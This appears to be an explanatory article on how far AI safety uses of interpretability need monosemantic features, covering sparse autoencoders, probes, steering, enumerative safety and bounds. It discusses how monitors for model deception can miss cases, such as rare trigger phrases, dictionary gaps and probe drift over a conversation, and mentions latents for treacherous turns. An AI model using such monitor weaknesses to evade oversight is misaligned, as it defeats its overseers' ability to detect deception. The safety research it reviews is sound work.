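# How much monosemanticity AI safety uses of interpretability require

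## What is a monosemantic unit, and what would it mean to need one?

A unit inside a neural network, such as a single neuron, is monosemantic, or pure, if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic, or mixed, if it responds to several unrelated ones. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks to explain what they do. Much of the field's effort has gone into finding pure units, partly in the hope of making AI systems safer. Someone who could read a model's concepts one by one might notice that it was deceiving its users or pursuing an undisclosed goal. Other researchers work on the same problems with tools that mix many concepts together, so it is an open question how much purity is needed for safety work, and the answer may differ between uses.

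### Features, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation, or h for short. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Neurons were an obvious place to look for concepts, but the results were disappointing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the same problem in image models back to work from 2013, in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

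One response is to look for concepts in directions in the space of activations instead of in single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by such a direction. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …. Each direction can involve many neurons.

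A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress many artificial features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the most important features when features were often present, but packed in extra ones at overlapping angles when features were rare. An active feature then looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with, but rare features seldom occur together, and the network can filter out faint signals.

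It is less certain that large language models use superposition than the idea's popularity suggests. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that they show strong superposition and agree quantitatively with a toy model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues mathematically that they have the capacity for it, provided that few features are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, still calls superposition in language models a hypothesis.

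Superposition would explain mixed neurons, but Bricken and colleagues show that they can also arise without it. In their example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of text, A to D, which never occur together and each have a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues had also tried to build language models without superposition, and the neurons stayed mixed.

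### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Most of the tools that bear on safety come down to three operations on the activation. The simplest is a linear probe:

score = w·h + b

A researcher collects labelled examples, such as activations from honest and dishonest answers, and fits the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high for one group and low for the other. A score above some threshold raises a flag. The researcher does not need to know which features w overlaps with. But a probe can use anything in h that correlates with the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables as one of the field's unsolved problems.

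A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a small network that takes in activations and tries to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The encoder computes how active latent i is, and the decoder adds up the directions dᵢ of the active latents:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = a + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for latent i, and a and cᵢ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

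‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher λ leads to fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise shrink the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ enormous.

This loss has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce purity as a by-product, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment. The expression eᵢ·h + cᵢ has the same form as a probe's score, so a latent is a probe trained without labels, and a person has to work out afterwards what it detects.

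Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran an early and influential experiment of this kind in 2023. They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of the researchers scored neurons and latents for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not even form a guess about it, while the median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. A one-layer model is very weak, which raised the worry that the method would not scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, and again found latents that people could interpret.

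The third operation, steering, changes the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a steering vector and α sets its strength and sign. The vector may come from a probe's weights, the average difference between two sets of activations, or an SAE. Clamping latent i to a value k amounts to adding (k − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ, so it is steering with a direction from the SAE's dictionary. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

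### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons and three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), can show how mixed neurons, pure directions and missed cases occur together. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best layout for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If feature 1 is at 45 degrees, feature 2 at 165 and feature 3 at 285, both neurons are mixed, since each responds to all three features.

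To detect feature 1, read the activation along the direction of feature 1. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so the score is

x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

With a threshold of 0.4, the eight possible inputs come out as follows.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score for feature 1 | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | −0.97 | 0.26 | −0.5 | no |
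| 3 | 0.26 | −0.97 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 and 2 | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.97 | −0.26 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1 | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The detector never raises a false alarm, so it is perfectly pure even though it reads two mixed neurons. It misses feature 1 only when features 2 and 3 are also present. If those two features occur independently of feature 1 and of each other, each with probability 0.01, the detector misses 1 in 10,000 cases of feature 1. If each has probability 0.5, it misses 1 in 4, even though the geometry and threshold are the same.

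A better dictionary would not fix this failure. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, as it is when none are present. Even an SAE that had learned the three correct directions would therefore give the same output in both cases. Flagging every zero activation as well would catch the missed cases, but if each feature has a 0.01 probability of being present, this would add about 970,000 false alarms for each extra case caught.

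### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Calling a latent "good" can mean several things. As early as 2020, *Curve detectors* argued separately for the causality, generality and purity of units in an image model. Five properties matter for safety uses: purity, sensitivity, completeness, causal effect and stability across contexts.

**Purity** is how often a unit's concept is present when the unit fires, and in practice it is a matter of degree. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues, but 81% of the tokens on which their "Arabic script" latent is active. The figure is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active, so how pure the unit looks depends on the choice of threshold. Purity also depends on what counts as one concept. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in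 the next and eleven in the largest. The first latent is surely pure for someone who wants to know whether a text is about San Francisco, even though the larger dictionaries have several. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) therefore does not treat monosemanticity as a fixed formal definition, because the verdict depends on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and the level of detail.

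**Sensitivity** is the share of all cases of the concept that the unit catches. A pure unit can still have low sensitivity. Suppose that an SAE has one latent for mammals and others for pigs, dogs and cows, and that 700 of 1,000 sentences about mammals concern those three animals. Training penalizes the SAE for every active latent, so it lowers the penalty by letting the pig, dog and cow latents carry the "mammal" part of the activation too and leaving the mammal latent off. The mammal latent then fires only on the other 300 sentences, all of which are about mammals. A researcher who reads those 300 sentences will find nothing wrong, even though the latent misses 70% of its concept.

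*A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this feature absorption. It proves that absorption lowers the SAE's loss when one feature (the child) implies another (the parent). In its toy SAE, the parent latent had exactly the right direction but didn't fire whenever the child feature was present. Real SAEs showed the same pattern on a task about the first letters of words. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the tokens that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

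A small minority of pure latents had poor sensitivity when Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested them in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were seriously insensitive, firing on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Bad test texts do not explain the misses, because human judges rated 79% of a sample of the missed texts as indistinguishable from texts that do activate the latent, against 83% for genuine examples. But the test covered only latents that were frequent and simple enough to study, about 2,000 of the 10,000 sampled, and Tian and colleagues warn that this filter may favour simple ones.

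**Completeness** is a property of the whole dictionary, not of any single latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can specify it jointly. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But nobody will find such a concept by reading through the list of latent names. The usual remedy is a wider dictionary, which covers more concepts, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

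**Causal effect** is the difference that a unit makes to the model's behaviour. Establishing it requires intervening on the unit, not just reading the text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues did this when they switched off the Arabic latent and saw the model's predictions of Arabic text get worse. A unit that detects a concept well may do little to produce it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave latents an input score for how well their activity matched their apparent meaning, and an output score for how well their effect on the output matched it. Latents with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. The experiments used only one family of models, Google's Gemma 2, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking latents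 purely by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering.

**Stability across contexts** means that a direction keeps its meaning as the surrounding text changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions in Google's Gemma 3. They included examples in which the user had told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not merely track what the model was about to say. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The probes still classified answers to basic science questions roughly correctly, but they now put factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic on the "non-factual" side. Since people can dispute which answers about a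 model's experiences are factual, the researchers also used a conversation about chakras and got the same result. Steering along such a direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

These directions came from probes, so the experiment does not show that an SAE's latents drift in the same way. It also does not show whether the direction changed its meaning or had represented something else all along, perhaps what the current character would assert. In the second case, the apparent instability comes from misidentifying the concept the unit is pure for. In both cases, a monitor built at the start of the conversation would be wrong by the end.

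The five properties are somewhat correlated. Tian and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.24 between interpretability and sensitivity, which is too weak for anyone to check purity and assume the rest. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71, over 40 combinations of data, model and SAE, between monosemanticity and a kind of stability. That kind of stability has to do with how distinguishable a unit is, not with drift within a conversation.

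### Required, sufficient or helpful

The claim that safety "needs" monosemanticity can mean at least three things. Monosemanticity is *required* for a use if no tool without it can do the job, *sufficient* if every tool with it can, and *helpful* if it makes success more likely or easier even though other tools can also do the job. A single tool that works without monosemanticity refutes the claim that it is required, though only in the setting where the tool was tested, and a single monosemantic tool that fails refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Helpfulness is harder to settle because it takes a fair comparison, in which the monosemantic tool and the alternative get the same data and effort.

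It also matters whether the neurons or the directions are supposed to be pure. In the triangle example, pure neurons were not required, since a weighted sum of two mixed neurons gave a detector without false alarms. But even with a pure direction, the detector missed every case in which the three features occurred together. How serious such misses are depends on the job. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 may be fine for a spam filter but unacceptable for a monitor that has to catch a single catastrophic act.

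Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring models, modifying them and predicting their behaviour among the field's practical goals. For safety, these can usefully be divided into four uses. The first is detecting a known behaviour of concern. Researchers have examples of it and want an alarm that catches nearly all cases without too many false alarms. The second is searching for a behaviour or objective that nobody has described yet. There are no labelled examples to train a probe on, so a dictionary of latents that people can read is clearly appealing. The third is steering, which has to change what the model does, preferably without damaging anything else. The fourth is showing that a model will *never* do a certain thing. Such a claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, and a dictionary with no latents for two fifths of London's boroughs could not support it, however pure its latents were.

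## Why was a complete list of pure features thought necessary for safety?

Enumerative safety is the plan to list and check all of a model's features in order to show that the model will never do a particular thing. "Toy Models of Superposition" contains an early statement of this plan. In its section on strategy, Elhage and colleagues explain that much of their interest in superposition was practical. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and a way to catch "unknown unknowns", meaning safety problems that nobody has thought to look for. They thought the most promising approach was to identify and check every feature in a model. Superposition is an obstacle to this because it hides the features from anyone who looks at single neurons.

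Eight months later, Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, called this goal a "north star" for the research at Anthropic. Machine learning usually deals in averages, such as how often a model errs on data like its training data. Safety, Olah points out, is about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. The two kinds of claim differ as follows:

Average claim: the model lies on only a small share of test inputs.

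Universal claim: for every input x, the model does not lie on x.

A complete set of features might let researchers establish the universal claim by giving them "a hook to enumerate over". Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks there is a significant chance it will not work.

### The argument in six premises

Neither text lays the argument out formally, but it seems to need six premises:

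1. Safety requires some claims about every possible input, such as "this model never deliberately deceives anyone".
2. Tests of behaviour cover only some inputs, so they cannot establish such a claim.
3. On every input, the model's behaviour comes from the same finite stock of features and the connections between them.
4. Researchers can list all of these features and leave none out.
5. Someone can check each feature on the list, because it stands for one thing whatever the other features are doing.
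6. Someone who has checked the features and their connections can rule out the behaviour.

If all six hold, researchers can establish a claim about every input without trying every input.

The argument needs completeness at premise 4 and purity at premise 5. If a list of perfectly pure features omits even one feature, that feature may be the one that drives the deception. A complete list of mixed units is easy to get, but nobody can interpret it. The neurons in a layer are one such list, because together they determine the activation exactly.

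Elhage and colleagues treat completeness and purity as equivalent requirements, and call any method of enumerating features a "solution to superposition". In a model without superposition, each feature has its own neuron, so a list of neurons is a list of features. Conversely, someone who knows all the feature directions can use compressed sensing, a mathematical technique for recovering a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. With high probability, this would convert the model's activations into those of a larger model with one feature per neuron.

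### Does a list escape the limits of testing?

Not every safety measure has to meet the demand in Premise 1, which makes most sense for acts that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once. Olah mentions that the demand could perhaps be relaxed to cover only "deliberate" failures, but adds that it is very unclear how to define "deliberate" formally.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Suppose testers draw a million inputs at random and the model never deceives anyone. If its true rate of deception on such inputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in a million. So the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But a model with a rate just under this limit could still deceive people in almost 300 of the next 100 million conversations. The calculation also applies only to inputs from the same source as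 the test inputs.

Whether a list of features avoids this problem depends on how researchers obtain it. If a model had no superposition, they could read the list off its architecture. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but this raised the loss. They expected removing it from a real language model to hurt performance a lot, because superposition may let such a model behave like a much larger one.

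An SAE learns its dictionary from a sample of activations instead. A model might turn deceptive only when it reads one particular phrase. Testers will miss the deception if their test inputs lack the phrase. The SAE will likewise miss the feature that responds to the phrase if the phrase is absent from its training data. The objection to testing in premise 2 therefore also applies to premise 4.

The sample may matter less than this suggests. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but a latent for insecure code also responded to images of people bypassing security measures. Some latents were also active in conversations in the format that Claude's users see, although the training text contained none. An existing latent can therefore generalize to new kinds of input, but this doesn't help with a feature for which the SAE never learned a latent.

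Elhage and colleagues concluded that understanding a model on a narrow range of inputs would not be enough for safety, which needs an account that holds for all the inputs a model normally sees and for unfamiliar ones too. In their toy models, features that occurred together were often at right angles to each other. A researcher could therefore hope to understand a model on a narrow range of inputs, where few of the active features interfere.

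### What would the list have to show?

The simplest result a complete list could show is that the model has no "deceptive behaviour" feature. Elhage and colleagues say in an endnote that this isn't quite what they want, because a model that needs to represent the world will represent its unpleasant parts too. For example, it could hardly summarise a spy novel without representing deceit.

Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Many of the passages that activated these latents most strongly read like film dialogue. The claim "this model has no feature for deception" is therefore surely false of this model. But Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, so the latents don't show that the model lies.

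The endnote suggests the subtler claim that no "deceptive behaviour" feature takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features and the weights through which they affect one another. An auditor might try to show, for example, that the deception features feed into the circuits for following a story's plot but never into those that determine the model's replies to the user.

This is much harder to establish than the absence of a feature, because it also requires a list of connections. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million latents that were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Two layers with 12 million latents each would have 144 trillion possible connections between them. Superposition also affects the weights, and Templeton and colleagues were increasingly worried that the resulting interference would make circuits hard to understand.

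Another weakness of premise 6 is that a model might mislead people without using a deception feature. It could represent what is true, what the user believes and which answer the user would like to hear, and combine the three into a misleading reply. Someone who checked each feature separately, without checking how the model combines them, would find nothing alarming, because an honest tutor needs all three as well.

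The hope that such combinations can be understood rests on work with small circuits. Olah quotes an earlier paper on image models, which says that statements about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. With enough effort, researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements like these. Neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues report doing this for a claim like "this model never lies", so premise 6 is still a conjecture.

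### What does purity contribute?

Purity matters because it lets a checker examine each unit separately and combine the results. Twenty on-or-off units have about a million joint states. A checker may have to consider all of them if each unit's meaning depends on the other nineteen, but twenty checks are enough if each unit means the same thing regardless of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this property decomposability and consider it the most important of those they discuss, because activation space is far too large to explore point by point.

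The mixed neurons in the triangle example lack this property. No single label for neuron 1 would help an auditor, because the auditor would always have to look at neuron 2 as well.

A pure feature can still be impossible to check. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as properties that humans understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold and might discover an important chemical structure that is new to science. A unit for that structure could be perfectly pure, but nobody would know how to label it on the list.

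The number of features is also a problem. At one minute per latent, a person would need 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, to check the 12 million active latents, and those cover only one layer of one model. Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organised in families, such as "word X in language Y", so that people can check a family at a time. He also takes seriously the alternative of letting AI systems do the checking, but is uneasy about it because auditors would then have to trust one AI system to establish whether they can trust another.

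So premise 5 requires units that are pure, understandable to people, and few or orderly enough to review. SAEs were designed with purity in mind.

### Are simple detectors unreliable under superposition?

Elhage and colleagues also make a claim that would matter even to someone with no interest in universal guarantees. They argue that superposition makes very basic methods unreliable. Suppose that a researcher has activations from known examples of deception and takes their common direction v. To test a new activation h, the researcher computes the cosine similarity:

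cos(h, v) = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

A high score is supposed to indicate deception. But under superposition, unrelated features can also raise the score if they have positive dot products with v.

The detector can give the same score to an activation with deception and to one without it. Suppose v, the direction of the deception feature, has length 1. Suppose also that ten harmless features have directions of length 1 that are at right angles to each other, and that each has a cosine of 0.1 with v. If all ten are active with strength 1, then h·v = 10 × 0.1 = 1 and ‖h‖ = √10, so the similarity is about 0.32. Now suppose instead that the deception feature and nine others are active with strength 1, and that all ten directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Again h·v = 1 and ‖h‖ = √10, so the similarity is about 0.32.

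The example is a worst case of sorts, because all ten overlaps have the same sign. If some were negative, they would partly cancel out. There is also a remedy that does not involve finding any pure features. Call the ten harmless directions u₁ to u₁₀ and use these weights instead of v:

w = v − 0.1 (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀)

Now w·uᵢ = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for each of the ten, while w·v = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the other nine features are at right angles to u₁ to u₁₀ as well, the score is 0.9 for the activation with deception and 0 for the one without it. A linear probe can learn such weights from labelled examples, provided they include cases where the ten harmless features are active without deception.

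The claim of Elhage and colleagues is therefore a stronger objection to raw similarity than to trained probes. They also predicted it from toy models rather than measuring it on a deception detector. Only experiments can show how much interference occurs in practice and whether training data covers it. Olah has a different worry, that a probe can detect dog heads in a layer that so far represents only snouts, fur and eyes.

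### How complete are the lists that exist?

The completeness premise has fared badly in experiments so far, and it is unclear what a complete list would contain. Elhage and colleagues give three possible definitions of a feature and commit to none of them. The one they had in mind counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably represent it with a dedicated neuron, but nobody can inspect such a network to check whether a list is complete.

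Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no estimate of the number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and no way of telling when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, though they also doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would have taken much more computing power than training the model.

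"Scaling Monosemanticity" found that its dictionaries mostly left out concepts that are rare in text. It took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each concept's name occurred in the training data with whether the concept had a latent. Common elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that were ever active.

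For the largest dictionary, this puts the threshold at a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion active latents. Language models do learn about very rare things. Elhage and colleagues note that models have learned about several of the paper's authors, who presumably account for far fewer than one in a million tokens.

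Rarity is a bigger worry for some dangerous concepts than for others. Betrayal is common in fiction, which may be why latents for it were easy to find. The gaps are more likely to involve things that hardly anyone writes about, such as a secret trigger phrase, or the difference between a character lying and the model itself lying to its user. Auditors would care most about these concepts, but would find it hard to measure how many were missing. Templeton and colleagues could count the missing London boroughs because a list of boroughs already existed, but no such list exists for dangerous concepts that auditors haven't thought of.

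### What does an SAE leave unexplained?

An auditor can also look for gaps by studying what an SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The auditor could perhaps ignore this error if it were random noise.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark report in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE reconstruction error isn't just noise. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length). Larger SAEs also mostly struggled with the same contexts as smaller ones.

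Compared with the rest of the error, the part that a linear function could not predict seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE might still learn, and new SAEs trained on it did worse. But when Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model got worse at predicting text, and the unpredictable part of the error accounted for a proportional amount of that decline.

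Because the length of the error is so predictable, an auditor seeking enumerative safety could know in advance on which inputs the dictionary does badly, but not what it misses there. A bigger dictionary may find some of what is missing. If the rest does not consist of sparse directions, no dictionary of this kind will list it, and premise 3 becomes doubtful as well as premise 4.

### Do SAEs find the true features when the answer is known?

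No one has the full list of features for a real language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by creating the features themselves. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations from about 20 active features at a time. Then they trained four modern types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. Matching these settings to the data gave the SAEs an advantage they don't have with real models, where nobody knows the right numbers.

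In one version of the test, all features were equally common. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE recovered almost none, although each explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three had a latent close to the true direction (cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw with cities and chemical elements. This shows that reconstruction can be good even when most features are missing from the list.

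The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real ones, and were very numerous for the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues prove that, in their toy model, accurately recovering k active features out of n requires a number of dimensions that grows at least in proportion to k log(n/k). With the test's values of k = 20 and n = 3,200, this expression is about 101, using natural logarithms, and the test had 100 dimensions. For one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, it is about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. The comparison is rough, because the constant of proportionality and the real number of features are unknown, but it suggests that the artificial test was harder in this respect than the real task.

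Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual quality scores can distinguish a good dictionary from a largely random one, using real activations from Google's Gemma 2. They compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the "frozen decoder", the latents' directions stayed at random values and only the encoder learned. In the "frozen encoder", the weights that decide what activates each latent stayed random. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

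The table gives the results for one type of SAE. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept. Editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
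| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The handicapped versions also had latents that looked pure. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

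This is less damning than it may sound, because the soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest to full training overall, is far from random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with a random vector and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that vector, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So these latents could be strongly aligned with real features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they had practically no chance of matching an arbitrary one exactly. The frozen decoder, whose directions were random, did much worse at editing. Across the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and in 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version.

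Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, but the criticism still matters for enumerative safety. Latents tied to random starting points score almost as well as ordinary ones, so an auditor who finds a clear, accurate description for nearly every latent on a list can't be sure from this that the list contains the model's own features. A latent can respond to a single concept without being one of the units that the model computes with, so high purity scores are weak evidence for premise 4.

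### How much coverage is enough?

Even a dictionary with few gaps may not support a universal claim. Suppose that k features matter for some dangerous behaviour and that the dictionary contains each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it contains all of them is

P(all found) = pᵏ

If each of ten features independently has a 90% chance of being found, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of finding all ten is about 90%. To have a 99% chance of finding all ten, each feature would need a chance of about 99.9%.

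These figures overstate the chance of finding all ten features, because they assume that every feature is equally likely to get a latent. Common features are nearly certain to get one, and rare features are not. For any given average, the chance of finding all ten is highest when the features have equal chances. If eight features are always found and the other two are each found half the time, the average is still 0.9, but the probability of finding all ten drops to 25%. If nine are always found and one never is, the average is again 0.9 and the probability is zero. If all ten were as rare as the concepts with an even chance of getting a latent, the probability would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

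The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that features are found independently. If rare features tend to be found or missed together, the chance of finding all of them is higher than the formula gives. If ten features with an even chance each were always found or missed together, the chance of finding all ten would be one half, which is still too low to justify the word "never".

### Could a bound replace the complete list?

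An auditor might not need a complete list if there were a guarantee that the missing features could have only a small effect. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme with this aim in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They argue that current tools optimise for accurate reconstruction or for descriptions that humans can understand, and cannot give guarantees about what they miss. The high scores of the soft-frozen SAEs illustrate this problem well.

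Their alternative borrows from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for describing a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of how much the ignored details can matter. Let X be some quantity that bears on safety, such as a measure of how deceptive the model's answer is. The researchers would split the model's activity into a part that they describe and a part that they neglect, and then try to show that

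|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε

for every change δ confined to the neglected part. If ε is small enough, whatever is hiding there cannot turn an honest answer into a deceptive one.

Such a bound would replace premise 4. It would also limit the need for purity, since nobody would have to name or separate the features in the neglected part. People would still have to understand the rest, but Greenspan and colleagues do not want the description of it to depend on an "arbitrary atomic unit".

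An SAE's reconstruction score can't replace this kind of bound. A score such as 65% of variance explained is an average over many tokens, while the bound has to hold in the worst case. The score also measures the size of the error, and a small part of the activation can have a large effect on what the model does. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In physics, "dangerously irrelevant" quantities seem to fade away at a coarse scale but still change the behaviour of the whole system, and a neural network could have features like that.

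The bound is still a goal. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove it first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they concede that it may weaken in realistic settings. They also think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict one. A probabilistic bound would be closer to the claims about averages that enumerative safety was meant to improve on.

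## Do single-concept features detect known behaviours better than ordinary probes?

Detecting a known behaviour is less demanding than ruling it out on every input. A monitor for harmful requests or lies needs only the features that indicate that behaviour, so gaps elsewhere in the dictionary don't matter. Researchers also have labelled examples, so they can train an ordinary linear probe and compare it with a detector built from SAE latents. Several groups have done this since early 2025, and the SAE detectors have rarely outperformed the probes.

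### Why did researchers expect SAE latents to win?

An ordinary probe has one weight for every number in the activation, so a probe on most current language models has thousands of weights. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise appears only in the particular training examples, and a probe trained on enough data does not learn it. Spurious correlations hold throughout one source of data but not elsewhere, as when all the harmful examples are commands. The true signal holds everywhere. More data from the same source does not separate the true signal from a spurious correlation, because both still predict the labels.

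A sparse SAE probe limits what there is to learn. It uses only a small set S of latents:

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(h), for i in S

Researchers usually fill S with the k latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups of examples. Smith and colleagues hoped that harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own latent or small cluster. A probe with only five or twenty latents would then have to rely on those concepts and could make little use of incidental differences in formatting.

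There was also reason to doubt that SAE probes would outperform ordinary ones. An SAE loses some of the information in the activation, and each latent is a linear function of the activation whenever it is active, so an SAE probe has little information that an ordinary probe lacks. It can do better only if using just a few latents improves generalization enough to outweigh the lost information.

### Harmful requests and unseen jailbreaks

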